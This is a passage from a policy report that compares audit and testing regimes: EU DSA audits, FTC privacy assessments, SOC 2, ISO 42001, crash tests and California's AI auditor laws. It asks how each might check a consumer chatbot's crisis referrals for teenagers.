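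Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, shows how this worked at Facebook. The DSA uses general terms that someone has to interpret, such as "timely" and "without undue delay". EY's contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, barred EY from interpreting the law, so where Meta had defined a term, EY cited Meta's definition. For example, Meta's limit for dealing with users' complaints was 72 hours. EY could check whether Facebook met that deadline, but not whether the deadline was short enough to comply with the law. If Adam's Law worked the same way, the invented app's operator could decide for itself what counts as a "timely" crisis referral.

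Auditors also tested very little. EY said it inspected "a submission" to check that Facebook confirms receipt when someone reports illegal content. Holznagel would have liked the auditors to send many reports and see how the platform responded, as testers did under an earlier German law on social media.

The auditors were most reluctant to judge algorithms. EY compared the code of YouTube's recommendation system with the company's public description of it, but declined to give any assurance about the design, operation or monitoring of YouTube's algorithms. KPMG and Deloitte included similar disclaimers in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn. In an audit of a chatbot, such a disclaimer would exclude the model and the crisis classifier, which make up most of the product.

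### Skipped duties and a new auditor for X

EY gave no opinion on 14 of Facebook's duties, including the protection of minors, because the Commission was already investigating Facebook's compliance with them. EY argued that the Commission might have important evidence that the firm hadn't seen. KPMG did the same for six of TikTok's duties. An industry group of accounting firms had recommended this approach, and Albert suspects that the firms feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. Holznagel finds no basis for the approach in the DSA and argues that an audit matters most where regulators suspect a breach.

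FTI Consulting, by contrast, gave opinions when it audited X, despite an open investigation, and some were negative. FTI found that X hadn't properly assessed how its recommendations, advertising and use of data contributed to risks. X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of its data risks but never produced it.

X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, saying that doing so might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision. For the next audit it hired BDO, which gave no conclusions on the duties under investigation. X and AliExpress were the only two of the first 19 services to change auditors. Companies may change auditors for good reasons, and some European rules require it, but X's change gives other auditors reason to fear that they could lose a client if they write a critical report.

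FTI has continued to criticise its clients. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI has rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for two years running. Pornhub still refuses to check users' ages across its site, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy.

### Are platforms doing better?

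KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds. Negative opinions became less common overall but much more common for some duties.

| Duty | Negative opinions, 2024 | Negative opinions, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All duties | 11% | 6% |
| Avoid manipulative design | 26% | 5% |
| Offer recommendations without profiling | 22% | 0% |
| Explain why the platform restricted a post | 26% | 5% |
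| Tell people promptly what happened to content they reported | 15% | 43% |
| Give priority to reports from approved expert groups | 0% | 23% |

Some of the improvement is probably real, because platforms can more easily add a missing setting or explanation once an auditor has identified it. But the second round included several platforms that were new to audits, and X had replaced the auditor that had criticized it most. KPMG audits platforms itself, so it has an interest in showing that audits work. It acknowledges that auditors described their testing inconsistently across reports.

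The overall opinions look much worse, with 19 of 23 services receiving a negative one in 2025. A service can meet most of its duties and still fail overall. BDO gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations, even though none of its opinions on individual duties was negative. Overall opinions are therefore a poor way to compare services. The shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX had not published a report by December 2025.

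Audits have at least made some of the platforms' private rules public. Facebook's audit revealed that the company counted users as "frequently" posting clearly illegal content only after they broke the rules seven times in a year, and then blocked them for 24 hours. People who think this is too lenient can now cite specific figures. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments* called the first reports the most comprehensive and independent analysis of the largest platforms so far.

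Liberties, a European civil rights group, compared the risk reports that the companies published in 2024 and 2025. It found no meaningful progress in how the companies describe and address threats to elections and public debate.

Companies had published only some of the third round of reports by 1 December 2026. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their child protection with guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025. A regulator can therefore make a vague duty more specific without a new law. Google has added new risks to its assessments, including people turning to AI when they are thinking about suicide and forming unhealthy relationships with chatbots. Scott and Jahangir caution that these documents don't show whether companies keep users safe.

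Some changes came from the European Commission instead of the auditors. In November 2026 it secured promises from Meta to make it easier to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. EY had skipped several of Facebook's duties in both areas in the first round of audits. The Commission can force changes that auditors can only recommend, but it has to choose its cases, while every designated service is audited.

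### Data for independent researchers

The DSA also lets outsiders study platforms without the company's invitation. Under Article 40, researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to investigate risks to society. Detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. Platforms must also let qualifying researchers use public data.

In the 2025 round, auditors gave no negative opinions on Article 40, though KPMG notes that they did little testing and that open investigations limited what they could conclude. That December the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The absence of negative opinions therefore didn't mean that every platform had complied.

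*Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) argues that the EU should extend data access to campaign groups and investigative journalists, and add a similar right to the AI Act. It also distinguishes audits by paid contractors from third-party audits, which are done by outsiders with no contract with the company. By that definition, the DSA's yearly audits aren't third-party audits, and data access matters partly because it lets outsiders check the results.

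Even finished reports can be hard to get. The Commission refused a request for a large social media platform's 2023 risk assessment. The European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration in the case.

### ChatGPT enters the European system

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI had reported 159 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* reports that OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

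The first designated services published their audits about 19 months after designation. If OpenAI follows the same timetable, a report on ChatGPT should appear around spring 2028, well before the first audits under Adam's Law are due. Europe could therefore produce the first compulsory, published audit of a general-purpose chatbot.

What that audit reveals about crisis referrals will depend on the auditor's approach. The DSA's specific duty to protect minors applies to platforms but not to search engines, so a missed referral would come under the general duty to assess and reduce risks to society, which covers harm to minors and to people's mental health. The auditor could use its right to relevant data to ask for logs and test results, but auditors have mostly checked procedures when assessing this duty. OpenAI could identify missed cries for help as a risk, list its safeguards and get a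 positive opinion without anyone measuring how often those safeguards fail.

The Commission could prevent this by publishing guidance on what an audit of a chatbot must test. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect the Commission's supervision over the coming months to answer many of the open questions. None of this would apply to the invented app unless it had more than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

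### Facebook's privacy assessments

The FTC often settles a case through a consent order, a binding agreement in which the company promises to change its conduct. Facebook's 2012 order required it to have an outside assessor examine its privacy practices every two years. Google had accepted a similar order in 2011. The assessors sent their reports to the FTC, and the public could usually read only redacted versions.

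EPIC (2018), an American privacy group, obtained one of these audit reports through a freedom of information request. In it, the accounting firm PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had worked with "sufficient effectiveness" during the two years to February 2017. But during part of that period, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had been collecting Facebook users' personal data without their permission, eventually from 87 million people. Facebook already knew about the misuse when PwC reported, according to Wccftech's *FTC and PwC’s 2017 Privacy Audit of Facebook*.

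PwC based its opinion on the privacy programme "set forth in Management's Assertion", Facebook's own description of how it protected privacy. Facebook (2018) told the FTC that this programme consisted of nine assertions, supported by 61 controls. This kind of assessment can show whether the listed controls work, but it can easily miss risks that none of them covers. For example, all 61 controls could work perfectly while an outside app's developer sells people's data, if no control tracks what the app does with the data after receiving it.

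Megan Gray, who had worked at the FTC, called this kind of assessment circular. As IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy* explains the criticism, a company asserts that its privacy programme is reasonable, and the assessor certifies the programme based on that assertion. The invented app's operator might state that its classifier scans every message for a list of 200 phrases. An assessor could confirm this without checking what happens when a teenager uses a phrase that isn't on the list.

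PwC had noticed a related problem much earlier. Facebook shared data with phone makers it had certified, but in 2013 PwC warned that Facebook had given it little evidence that it checked those companies' claims about their own practices. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* reports that Facebook responded by changing the standard for the next two assessments. PwC's warning was useful, but Facebook could remove the problem from the assessment without fixing it.

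An outsider also caught Google getting round the privacy settings of Apple's Safari browser before Google's assessors had taken any public action. A Stanford graduate student discovered this in 2012 by testing what the product did, which a review of written controls may never do. Google paid $22.5 million that August to settle the FTC's charge that it had violated the agency's order.

### What changed when assessors needed their own evidence

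PwC's assessments grew more critical after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke. Its 2019 report, for example, found that Facebook had mismanaged the privacy training its staff were supposed to receive, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. The old order still applied at the time, so public attention may have mattered as much as the rules.

The FTC then imposed a $5 billion penalty and a stricter order on Facebook. The assessor now needs the FTC's approval and may not base conclusions on management's assertions, and Facebook may not mislead the assessor. According to JD Supra's *FTC Unfriends Facebook*, a privacy committee of the board also meets the assessor without management present.

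The consultancy Protiviti carried out the first assessment under these terms. It judged Facebook against principles from the US government's standards institute, NIST, instead of the company's own assertions. MLex's *Facebook’s comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses* reports that Protiviti found Facebook had laid the foundations for better privacy but had moved too slowly in several areas. Facebook and the FTC redacted some of the details. Facebook's privacy programme had also grown a great deal, so the new rules don't fully explain the more critical result. But an assessor who must gather independent evidence can at least find problems that management didn't mention.

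### Lessons for an audit of a chatbot

New York let employers decide whether their tools needed an audit, and outsiders couldn't check those decisions. The EU largely avoided this problem by setting a threshold based on user numbers and having the Commission designate each service. Adam's Law falls in between because its revenue threshold is clear but operators assess the risk of their own updates.

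Precise criteria help only if they measure the right thing. New York's formula is much clearer than the DSA's "undue delay", but an auditor can apply it correctly and still miss discrimination against disabled people, because the law doesn't require testing for it. The auditor of the invented app should therefore be free to report failures outside the agreed criteria.

In all three regimes, the audited company paid the auditor. This gives auditors a reason to be lenient, as X's change of auditor suggests, but FTI still wrote a critical report on X, and Protiviti wrote one on Facebook. The rules about evidence and the regulator's control over who does the audit also seem to matter.

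Finally, a critical report has little effect unless someone acts on it. X refused FTI's recommendations, and the Commission fined it €120 million, but for other breaches. New York's department could impose fines but rarely found violations. California's Attorney General will normally see only a summary, so may have even less to act on.

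## Which other audit and testing regimes could be adapted?

Accountants and certification bodies mostly examine how a company runs itself, while test laboratories examine the products it sells. Most AI assurance schemes have so far followed the accountants' approach, which was the easy choice because companies already hire accountants to check their security. But the laboratories' methods may be more useful for auditing a consumer chatbot.

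| Regime | What the examiner judges | Criteria | Access | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial statement audit | A company's accounts | Accounting rules | Books, staff, and confirmation from banks and customers | For listed companies, the accounts and the auditor's opinion |
| SOC 2 report | A service company's controls over security and related matters | The accounting profession's published criteria | The company's description of its system, records and staff | Usually little, because the report goes to customers in confidence |
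| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How an organisation manages AI | An international standard | Documents, records and interviews | That the certificate exists and what it covers |
| AI Controls Matrix | Controls for AI security and governance | A published list of controls | Policies, test reports, logs and settings | An entry in a public registry, if the company lists itself |
| Children's product tests (US) | Samples of the product | Federal safety rules | Samples that the maker submits | Mainly recalls and complaints |
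| Crash-test ratings | A car | Published test procedures | Cars that the testers choose | A score for each model |
| App-store review | An app and its updates | The store's rules | The app, often with a test account | That the app is in the store |
| Medical Device Single Audit Program | A device maker's quality system | An international standard and five countries' rules | Sites, records and staff | Very little, because reports go to regulators |

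### Financial audits

A financial auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts present its finances fairly, in all material respects. An error is material if it could change the decisions of someone who relies on the accounts. The auditor tests samples of transactions and offers "reasonable assurance", which means high confidence but not certainty. Many people wrongly think a clean opinion rules out fraud, which Brundage and colleagues call an "expectations gap". A parent could easily misread a clean audit of a chatbot in the same way.

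Auditors would need to adjust materiality somewhat for the invented app. A small error in a large company's accounts hardly matters relative to the total, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out. But a missed cry for help is no less serious because the app handled 30,000 others well. The auditor and operator would have to agree in advance on the number and seriousness of misses that would prevent a clean opinion.

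External confirmation is easier to adapt. To check a bank balance, a careful auditor asks the bank directly instead of accepting a statement from the company. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion supposedly in Philippine bank accounts probably didn't exist. The Financial Times reported that its auditor, EY, had for years relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee without asking the bank that supposedly held the money. A chatbot's auditor could do the equivalent by looking for its own test conversations in the operator's logs.

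Even a mature auditing profession makes many mistakes. The PCAOB, the US board that inspects the auditors of listed companies, found that auditors hadn't gathered enough evidence in about 39% of the audits it reviewed in 2024. Inspectors pick many of those audits because they look risky, so the share overstates the problem. The Journal of Accountancy reports that such cases fell significantly in the 2025 inspections.

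### Controls reports

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on the controls of a company that provides services to others, such as a cloud storage firm. A control is a procedure or mechanism meant to prevent or catch a problem, like a rule that two engineers must approve every software change. EY lists five categories that a report can cover: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

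Of the five categories, processing integrity, which concerns whether a system handles data completely, accurately and on time, comes closest to covering what a chatbot tells a suicidal teenager, though none covers it directly. Suppose the invented app's operator includes a control under this category that requires staff to review flagged conversations every working day. The accountant picks 25 days at random and finds a completed review for each. By the same reasoning as the 3/*n* rule, the accountant can be 95% confident that staff skipped the review on no more than about 11% of days.

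That is a fair conclusion about the staff, but it doesn't show how many suicidal messages the app misses, because the reviewers only see flagged conversations. A control that requires the operator to test the crisis filter before every release has a similar weakness, because the operator could fully comply using outdated questions and a pass mark of 80%. An honest and competent accountant can therefore issue a clean report on an app that often fails its users.

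The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), which publishes the SOC 2 criteria, proposed new ones in October 2026. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports that they add "points of focus" on subjects including AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation and automated decisions. Under the current criteria, points of focus guide an accountant's judgment but aren't separate requirements. If approved, the new criteria would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027.

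A November proposal to update the criteria for a company's description of its own system may matter as much (O'Bannon, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026). That description sets the boundaries of the accountant's work. As with PwC's assessments of Facebook, a reader would learn nothing from a clean report about anything the company had left out of its description, such as the invented app's crisis classifier. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) advises users of SOC 2 reports to look closely at their scope, the rigour of the tests and the findings.

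### Hundreds of nearly identical reports

Some compliance reports may not rest on any real examination. In 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a startup that sells software for preparing these reports, of faking them on a large scale. In *Delve*, DeepDelver alleged that the company supplied evidence of board meetings, tests and processes that never happened, and wrote conclusions that auditors simply signed. Corporate Compliance Insights describes an analysis of a leaked spreadsheet that allegedly showed that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical.

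Delve told Inc. in January that it had over 1,000 customers. Delve disputes parts of the allegations, according to the law blog Workplace Privacy Report. The Tech (2026), an MIT newspaper, reports that Delve is no longer in the directory of Y Combinator, the startup investor that backed it.

The accounting profession was worried about copied work too. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes a May 2026 alert to the accountants who check other firms' work. In it, the AICPA warned about firms whose SOC 2 engagements have identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients. The AICPA considers such engagements "nonconforming", meaning they don't meet professional standards. It told reviewers that one file is often not enough to reveal the problem, and that they may need to compare about five where the risk looks high.

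A copied report can look convincing to a customer who receives only that one confidential report and can't compare it with others. Chatbot auditors could make copying much riskier by filing full reports with one regulator, even if the public saw only part of them. Under Adam's Law, California's Attorney General will normally receive only operators' summaries, and so will have little material for detecting copied reports by comparison.

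### Certificates for managing AI

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers an organisation's policies, roles and procedures for developing or using AI. The organisation must assess risks, consider how its systems affect people, audit itself and correct what it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation has to justify leaving any out. A certification body reads the documents, then uses interviews and records to check whether staff follow them. Certificates typically last three years, with yearly checks in between.

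A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, followed in July 2025. It sets requirements for certification bodies, including what their auditors must know and how long they should spend on an audit. This should make certificates more consistent and rushed audits harder to justify, but it doesn't add a test of the product.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received ISO 42001 certification. A parent could reasonably take this as evidence that the company has an organised way of managing AI risks. But the standard sets no maximum failure rate for anything Claude does, so two companies with the same certificate could have chatbots that fail at very different rates.

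The AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, comes closer to covering the product itself. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) is for audits of companies that build end-user applications on top of models, as the invented app's operator does. One control requires the operator to filter or block unwanted output "according to organisational policies" and the law. The auditor checks that suitable processes and technical measures exist, regular red teaming covers unsafe output, the findings lead to improvements, and the operator has defined metrics for unsafe output and reviews them.

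An auditor following these steps would probably ask how often the crisis filter misses something, which is more than most SOC 2 reports would cover. But the guidelines set no limit on misses, and they let the operator's policies define much of what counts as unwanted. Most of their examples concern computer security, such as malicious instructions hidden in a prompt, rather than harm to a vulnerable user.

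Any chatbot audit should copy some of the guidelines' checks. The auditor looks for logs that record which version was running, results from trial releases to a small share of users, and proof that the operator can reverse a bad update. For the invented app, the logs could show which version gave a teenager a particular reply.

AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, includes repeated testing. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also insures agents, launched it in 2025. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, counts more than 50 controls in six areas, including safety and reliability. The Cloud Security Alliance says certification requires quarterly red teaming and a yearly review of operational, legal and technical controls. Schellman and Sensiba, two audit firms with a commercial interest in AIUC-1, present it as a technical complement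 to the higher-level ISO 42001.

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. It is still being piloted, and Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners present it as a review of business risk. That suits a bank choosing a customer service agent, but a missed crisis referral could pose a very large risk to the user even if the risk to the business is small.

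### Testing toys and cars

Under a 2008 law, American makers and importers of children's products must send samples to an independent laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission accepts. The laboratory tests them against fixed limits, such as 100 parts per million of lead in materials that a child can touch. The company then certifies the product. It must have the product tested again after a material change and at regular intervals while production continues, usually at least once a year.

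Independent laboratories avoid the conflict of interest that companies can face when they certify their own products, even in well-regulated industries. Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX before two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. Brundage and colleagues cite internal surveys in which 39% of the Boeing employees who acted for the aviation regulator reported undue pressure from managers.

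A talking bear for young children also needs these laboratory tests, but they check for dangers such as lead paint and small parts that a child might swallow. The bear could pass them all and still tell a child where to find matches. Regulators could add a test of what toys say, using the existing system of accepted laboratories, certificates and recalls. But the maker would still supply the samples, so it could submit a bear that runs on a more cautious model than the bears it sells.

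Crash-test programmes choose the cars they test. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, normally buys cars from dealers, crashes them and publishes a rating for each model. A carmaker can't keep a bad rating secret, and buyers can compare models without reading a technical report.

The institute's experience also shows that companies may improve a product only where it is tested. In 2012 the institute introduced a crash test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier, and many carmakers strengthened their cars in response. It later ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one performed well enough for a good rating.

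An operator could do much the same with a chatbot by training it on known test questions, which is another reason for testers to keep the wording secret and change it each round. Testers should also try similar cases that the usual score doesn't cover, as the institute did. For example, if the app does well with teenagers who write in English, they might try the same conversations in Spanish.

### App stores and medical devices

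Apple and Google review apps before admitting them to their stores, using automated scans and human reviewers. Both companies check for malicious software, misleading claims and breaches of their rules on privacy and harmful content. Google Play can show that an independent laboratory has checked an app's security. Stores have a lot of power over small operators, as Amazon's removal of AI toys showed. They could require evidence of a behavioural test before listing a companion app.

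But an app store reviews the software on the phone, while the invented app's model, system prompt and crisis classifier all run on the operator's servers. The operator could replace all three without submitting anything to the store.

The Medical Device Single Audit Program offers a better model for repeated audits under several countries' laws. A recognised auditing organisation examines a device maker's quality system, and regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States can all use the results of that one audit. Auditors visit every year in a three-year cycle. An operator with users in California, Britain and the EU might be more willing to give auditors deeper access if one audit satisfied all three.

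The programme also grades each failing from 1 to 5 by a published formula. A first-time failing that directly affects devices starts at 3. The grade rises by one if the company had no written procedure, and by another if faulty devices reached the market. If the invented app's operator had no procedure for testing its crisis filter after updates, and a faulty version reached users, the same formula would give a grade 5. The auditing organisation must tell regulators about a grade 5 within five working days, without waiting for the company to summarise the report.

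Device makers must also check their suppliers, and Davis and colleagues cite supplier audits as a precedent for AI. The operator of an app that rents its model depends heavily on a supplier it may know little about. Davis and colleagues describe how the Argentine financial company Belo lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which affected more than 60 accounts. Belo could appeal only through an online form. Auditors of the invented app should check what happens to a distressed user if the model suddenly changes or becomes unavailable.

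### When the product keeps changing

A crash test of one car is informative about others of the same model because they are almost identical, but a chatbot's answers vary even when nobody has changed it.

Suppose a laboratory runs 20 crisis scenarios on the invented app every week and fails the app if it misses a single referral. The app misses 2% of referrals and never changes. Its chance of passing in any week is 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or about 67%, so it would fail in about 17 weeks of the year. Someone reading the results could think the operator kept breaking and repairing the app. The laboratory should instead publish a failure rate with a margin of error, based on many more conversations.

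Frequent updates make that difficult. A tester would need about 1,100 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of noticing that the failure rate had doubled from 2% to 4%, at the usual 5% false-alarm rate. At Wang and colleagues' pace in the chat window, 1,100 conversations of 20 turns would take about 18 days. An operator that updated its app every week would have released two more versions by then.

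Medical device regulation partly addresses the problem of products that change after they are tested. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI devices submit a "predetermined change control plan", which sets out the changes they expect to make, how they will test them and what results they must achieve. They can then make those changes without a new application for each one. The invented app's operator could agree a similar plan with its auditor. Rewording a greeting might need no new test, while a new model or crisis filter would have to pass tests on a fixed set of conversations before release.

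Brundage and colleagues suggest checking each part more often the faster it changes. An auditor might periodically examine slow-moving matters such as management and safety culture, review major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor the product's behaviour automatically in between. A yearly certificate suits management and safety culture much better than it suits the product's behaviour.

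Singapore has tried testing complete applications instead of models alone. In its Global AI Assurance Pilot, the AI Verify Foundation and the government's media and technology agency paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 testing firms. The results, from May 2025, suggest that general benchmarks are a poor substitute for tests designed for a particular application. Many participants lacked realistic test data and had to create it. Testers also found it useful to examine an application's intermediate steps, and to use language models as graders as long as people checked the grading.

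These lessons apply directly to the invented app, whose auditor would need realistic teenage conversations and a way to test the crisis classifier separately. But the pilot's participants volunteered, most of the applications served businesses or professionals, and the published case studies weren't pass-or-fail verdicts. The pilot shows that outside firms can test deployed applications with the deployer's help, though it is weaker evidence about what would happen with a reluctant deployer.

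### Two examinations of the invented app

The invented app could get both a controls report and a crash-test-style score. For the controls report, an accountant would spend two months with the operator's staff and records. For the score, a separate team would use ordinary accounts, some of them several months old, to hold 400 conversations in which the user says directly that they want to die and 400 in which the user only hints at it.

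The accountant finds that the operator tests every update, investigates incidents and measures its referral rate, which is 99%. The operator gets a clean report. The testers find proper referrals in 98% of the direct conversations (with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points) and 70% of the others (about 4.5 points). They publish the figures separately because an average of 84% would hide the weakness in the second group.

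Both results could be accurate. If the operator calculates its 99% only from conversations that the classifier flagged, the figure leaves out most of the hints. The testers can see that the app misses hints but not why. The accountant can find the explanation in the operator's formula, but has no reason to check for it until the testers publish.

Each examination would catch some problems that the other would miss.

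| Problem | Controls report | Behavioural score |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier misses indirect hints | Misses it, unless the operator measures it properly | Catches it |
| The classifier goes offline for six hours | Catches it if the incident records are complete | Misses it, unless a test happens to be running |
| Nobody reads users' reports on Saturdays | Probably catches it | Misses it |
| Safeguards weaken after three months of chats | Misses it, unless the operator tests old accounts | Catches it if the testers use old accounts |
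| An update makes replies worse | Shows whether the operator tested the update | Catches a large change in the next round |
| The operator trains the app on known test questions | May find evidence in records or interviews | Misses it, unless the testers change the questions |

If an operator will accept only one of the two, the score is better for checking the claim about crisis referrals because it measures what users receive. The controls report would be better for checking a claim about how staff handle complaints. Adam's Law emphasizes policies and documents, so it requires something much closer to the controls report.

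The two would work best if each helped decide what the other examined. The testers could run their conversations first and give the accountant the failures to trace through the logs. The accountant could then tell the testers which parts of the app had changed most often or caused the most incidents, so they could focus on those in the next round. The accountant could also confirm which versions the testers had used and whether the operator had rerun the agreed tests after each important update. If the operator hadn't, the published score would lapse.

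AIUC-1 already combines tests with a review of controls, but its quarterly tests would be too infrequent for this app. With weekly updates, about 13 versions would come out between tests. Red teaming alone also wouldn't provide a failure rate, whereas the 800 conversations do.

Anyone who buys a car may crash-test it without the manufacturer's permission, but testers of a consumer AI product would probably need the operator's permission to register as fictional teenagers.

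## Who would carry out the audits, and who would pay?

Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, but the profession that would do this work barely exists. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) point out in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law requires auditors to have competence and experience with technical experts, but creates no licence, register or disciplinary board. They co-founded an AI assurance company, so they would benefit from a new profession. But NetChoice (2026), a trade association that opposed the law, described the same shortage in May, telling Illinois lawmakers that there were no certified auditors, recognised standards or established methods for such audits.

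*Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the lack of prepared auditors a weak objection to mandatory audits, because the 2028 start gives them time to prepare. Accounting firms have little reason to train staff for audits that nobody has to buy. Still, a deadline doesn't guarantee good auditors. The EU found firms for its first platform audits, but they tested very little and avoided judging algorithms.

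An audit of a consumer product also needs different skills from an audit for catastrophic risk. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the testing company Humane Intelligence, says marketing the same product to under-18s instead of adults "will completely change the game". The invented app's auditor would need staff who know how suicidal teenagers write and staff who can read a classifier's logs.

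### The candidates

No existing type of organisation has everything the invented app's audit would need.

| Candidate | What it offers | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting firms | Experience with evidence, independence rules and signed opinions | Methods for testing how a chatbot behaves |
| Security testing firms | Skill at breaking into systems and getting round filters | Experience in measuring how often ordinary users encounter a failure |
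| Non-profit evaluators | Technical knowledge of advanced models | Staff, stable funding and, so far, much interest in consumer harm |
| Universities | Research methods and freedom to publish | Long-term funding and access to the operator's records |
| Consumer groups | Experience of testing products as customers use them | Inside access, and sometimes the appearance of neutrality |
| Government institutes | Public authority and, in some countries, early access to models | A focus on consumer products, and protection from political changes |

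The best-known evaluators have been careful about calling themselves auditors. An early statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, explains that METR did not mean to claim it had audited anything. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, says few outside organisations can assess advanced models rigorously and securely.

Mixed teams could fill some of these gaps. In January Miles Brundage, who led the proposal for four assurance levels, launched AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI audits but won't carry them out. He suggested in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) that an audit firm, security testers, a safety non-profit and an academic could work together. For the invented app, the team should also include a specialist in adolescent mental health. Kahn notes that the few people who understand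 both AI and governance often get lucrative job offers from the companies they would audit.

Customers also have trouble telling good auditors from bad ones, since an impressive online profile doesn't show whether someone has ever audited an AI system. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that because of this problem he would create accreditation before any other part of the profession.

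### Who controls the test

Even a skilled evaluator may depend on someone else to run its tests. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, propose a framework with four parts:

- Power: who decides what to test and how (design authority), and who controls the computers, data, funding and model access (infrastructure authority)?
- Access: on what terms can the evaluator use these resources, and for how long?
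- Adequacy: are the resources and methods good enough for the purpose, and do they suit the place where people use the system?
- Independence: can the evaluator choose what to test, run the test, publish the results and continue without anyone else's approval?

The analysis covered 12 African evaluation projects and three joint tests by government AI institutes. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents, the automated grading was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing for that test, but according to the published reports, the lead institute ran them. Canada's institute also has no documented role in running the models in any of the joint tests, so national income alone doesn't explain which institutes run the models.

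In the African projects, evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the infrastructure achieved partial independence at most. In the two projects where evaluators controlled both, they achieved high independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, since they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Twelve projects are too few for a statistical conclusion.

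The distinction is still useful for consumer audits. A university could design an excellent test of the invented app's crisis referrals but run it on accounts the operator can close at any time. An accounting firm could have good access to the operator's records but a contract that limits what it may judge, as EY had at Facebook.

### California's register of auditors

Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) quotes him arguing that recent incidents had reinforced the need for "meaningful safeguards".

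AB 1405 creates a public register, and from 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without being on it. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI product needs to comply with state law. A consumer group that tests a chatbot on its own initiative probably won't have to register, since it has no client and isn't examining internal controls.

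To register, an auditor pays a fee and lists its certifications and the laws it audits under. It also describes its standard procedure and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The final text in CalMatters doesn't require an exam or any previous AI audits, though the state can add professional standards later. Auditors must make sure each team has the necessary skills, but the invented app's operator won't be able to tell from the register which auditors are good.

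The conduct rules are stricter. A registered auditor may not assess a system that it helped to design or run. It may not assign anyone who, as an employee of the operator in the previous 12 months, had a significant role in the work being audited. Nobody working on the audit may negotiate for a job with the operator during the audit. Earlier drafts would have barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the final law doesn't, so an auditor could start negotiating for one as soon as the audit ends.

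Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct to the state, which can remove the auditor from the register, and an auditor may not punish its employees for making such a report. Licensed accountants can meet the rules on independence and report contents by following their profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This should make it easier for accounting firms to enter the market, but those standards weren't written for testing chatbots.

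### Designated verifiers and their critics

The second law, SB 813, lets California's Government Operations Agency designate some auditors as independent verification organizations. By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish the application requirements and criteria and develop a procedure for suspending or ending a designation. It must consider whether applicants can assess an AI system's risks, employ enough technical experts and stay independent. Designated organizations may charge market rates to the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result.

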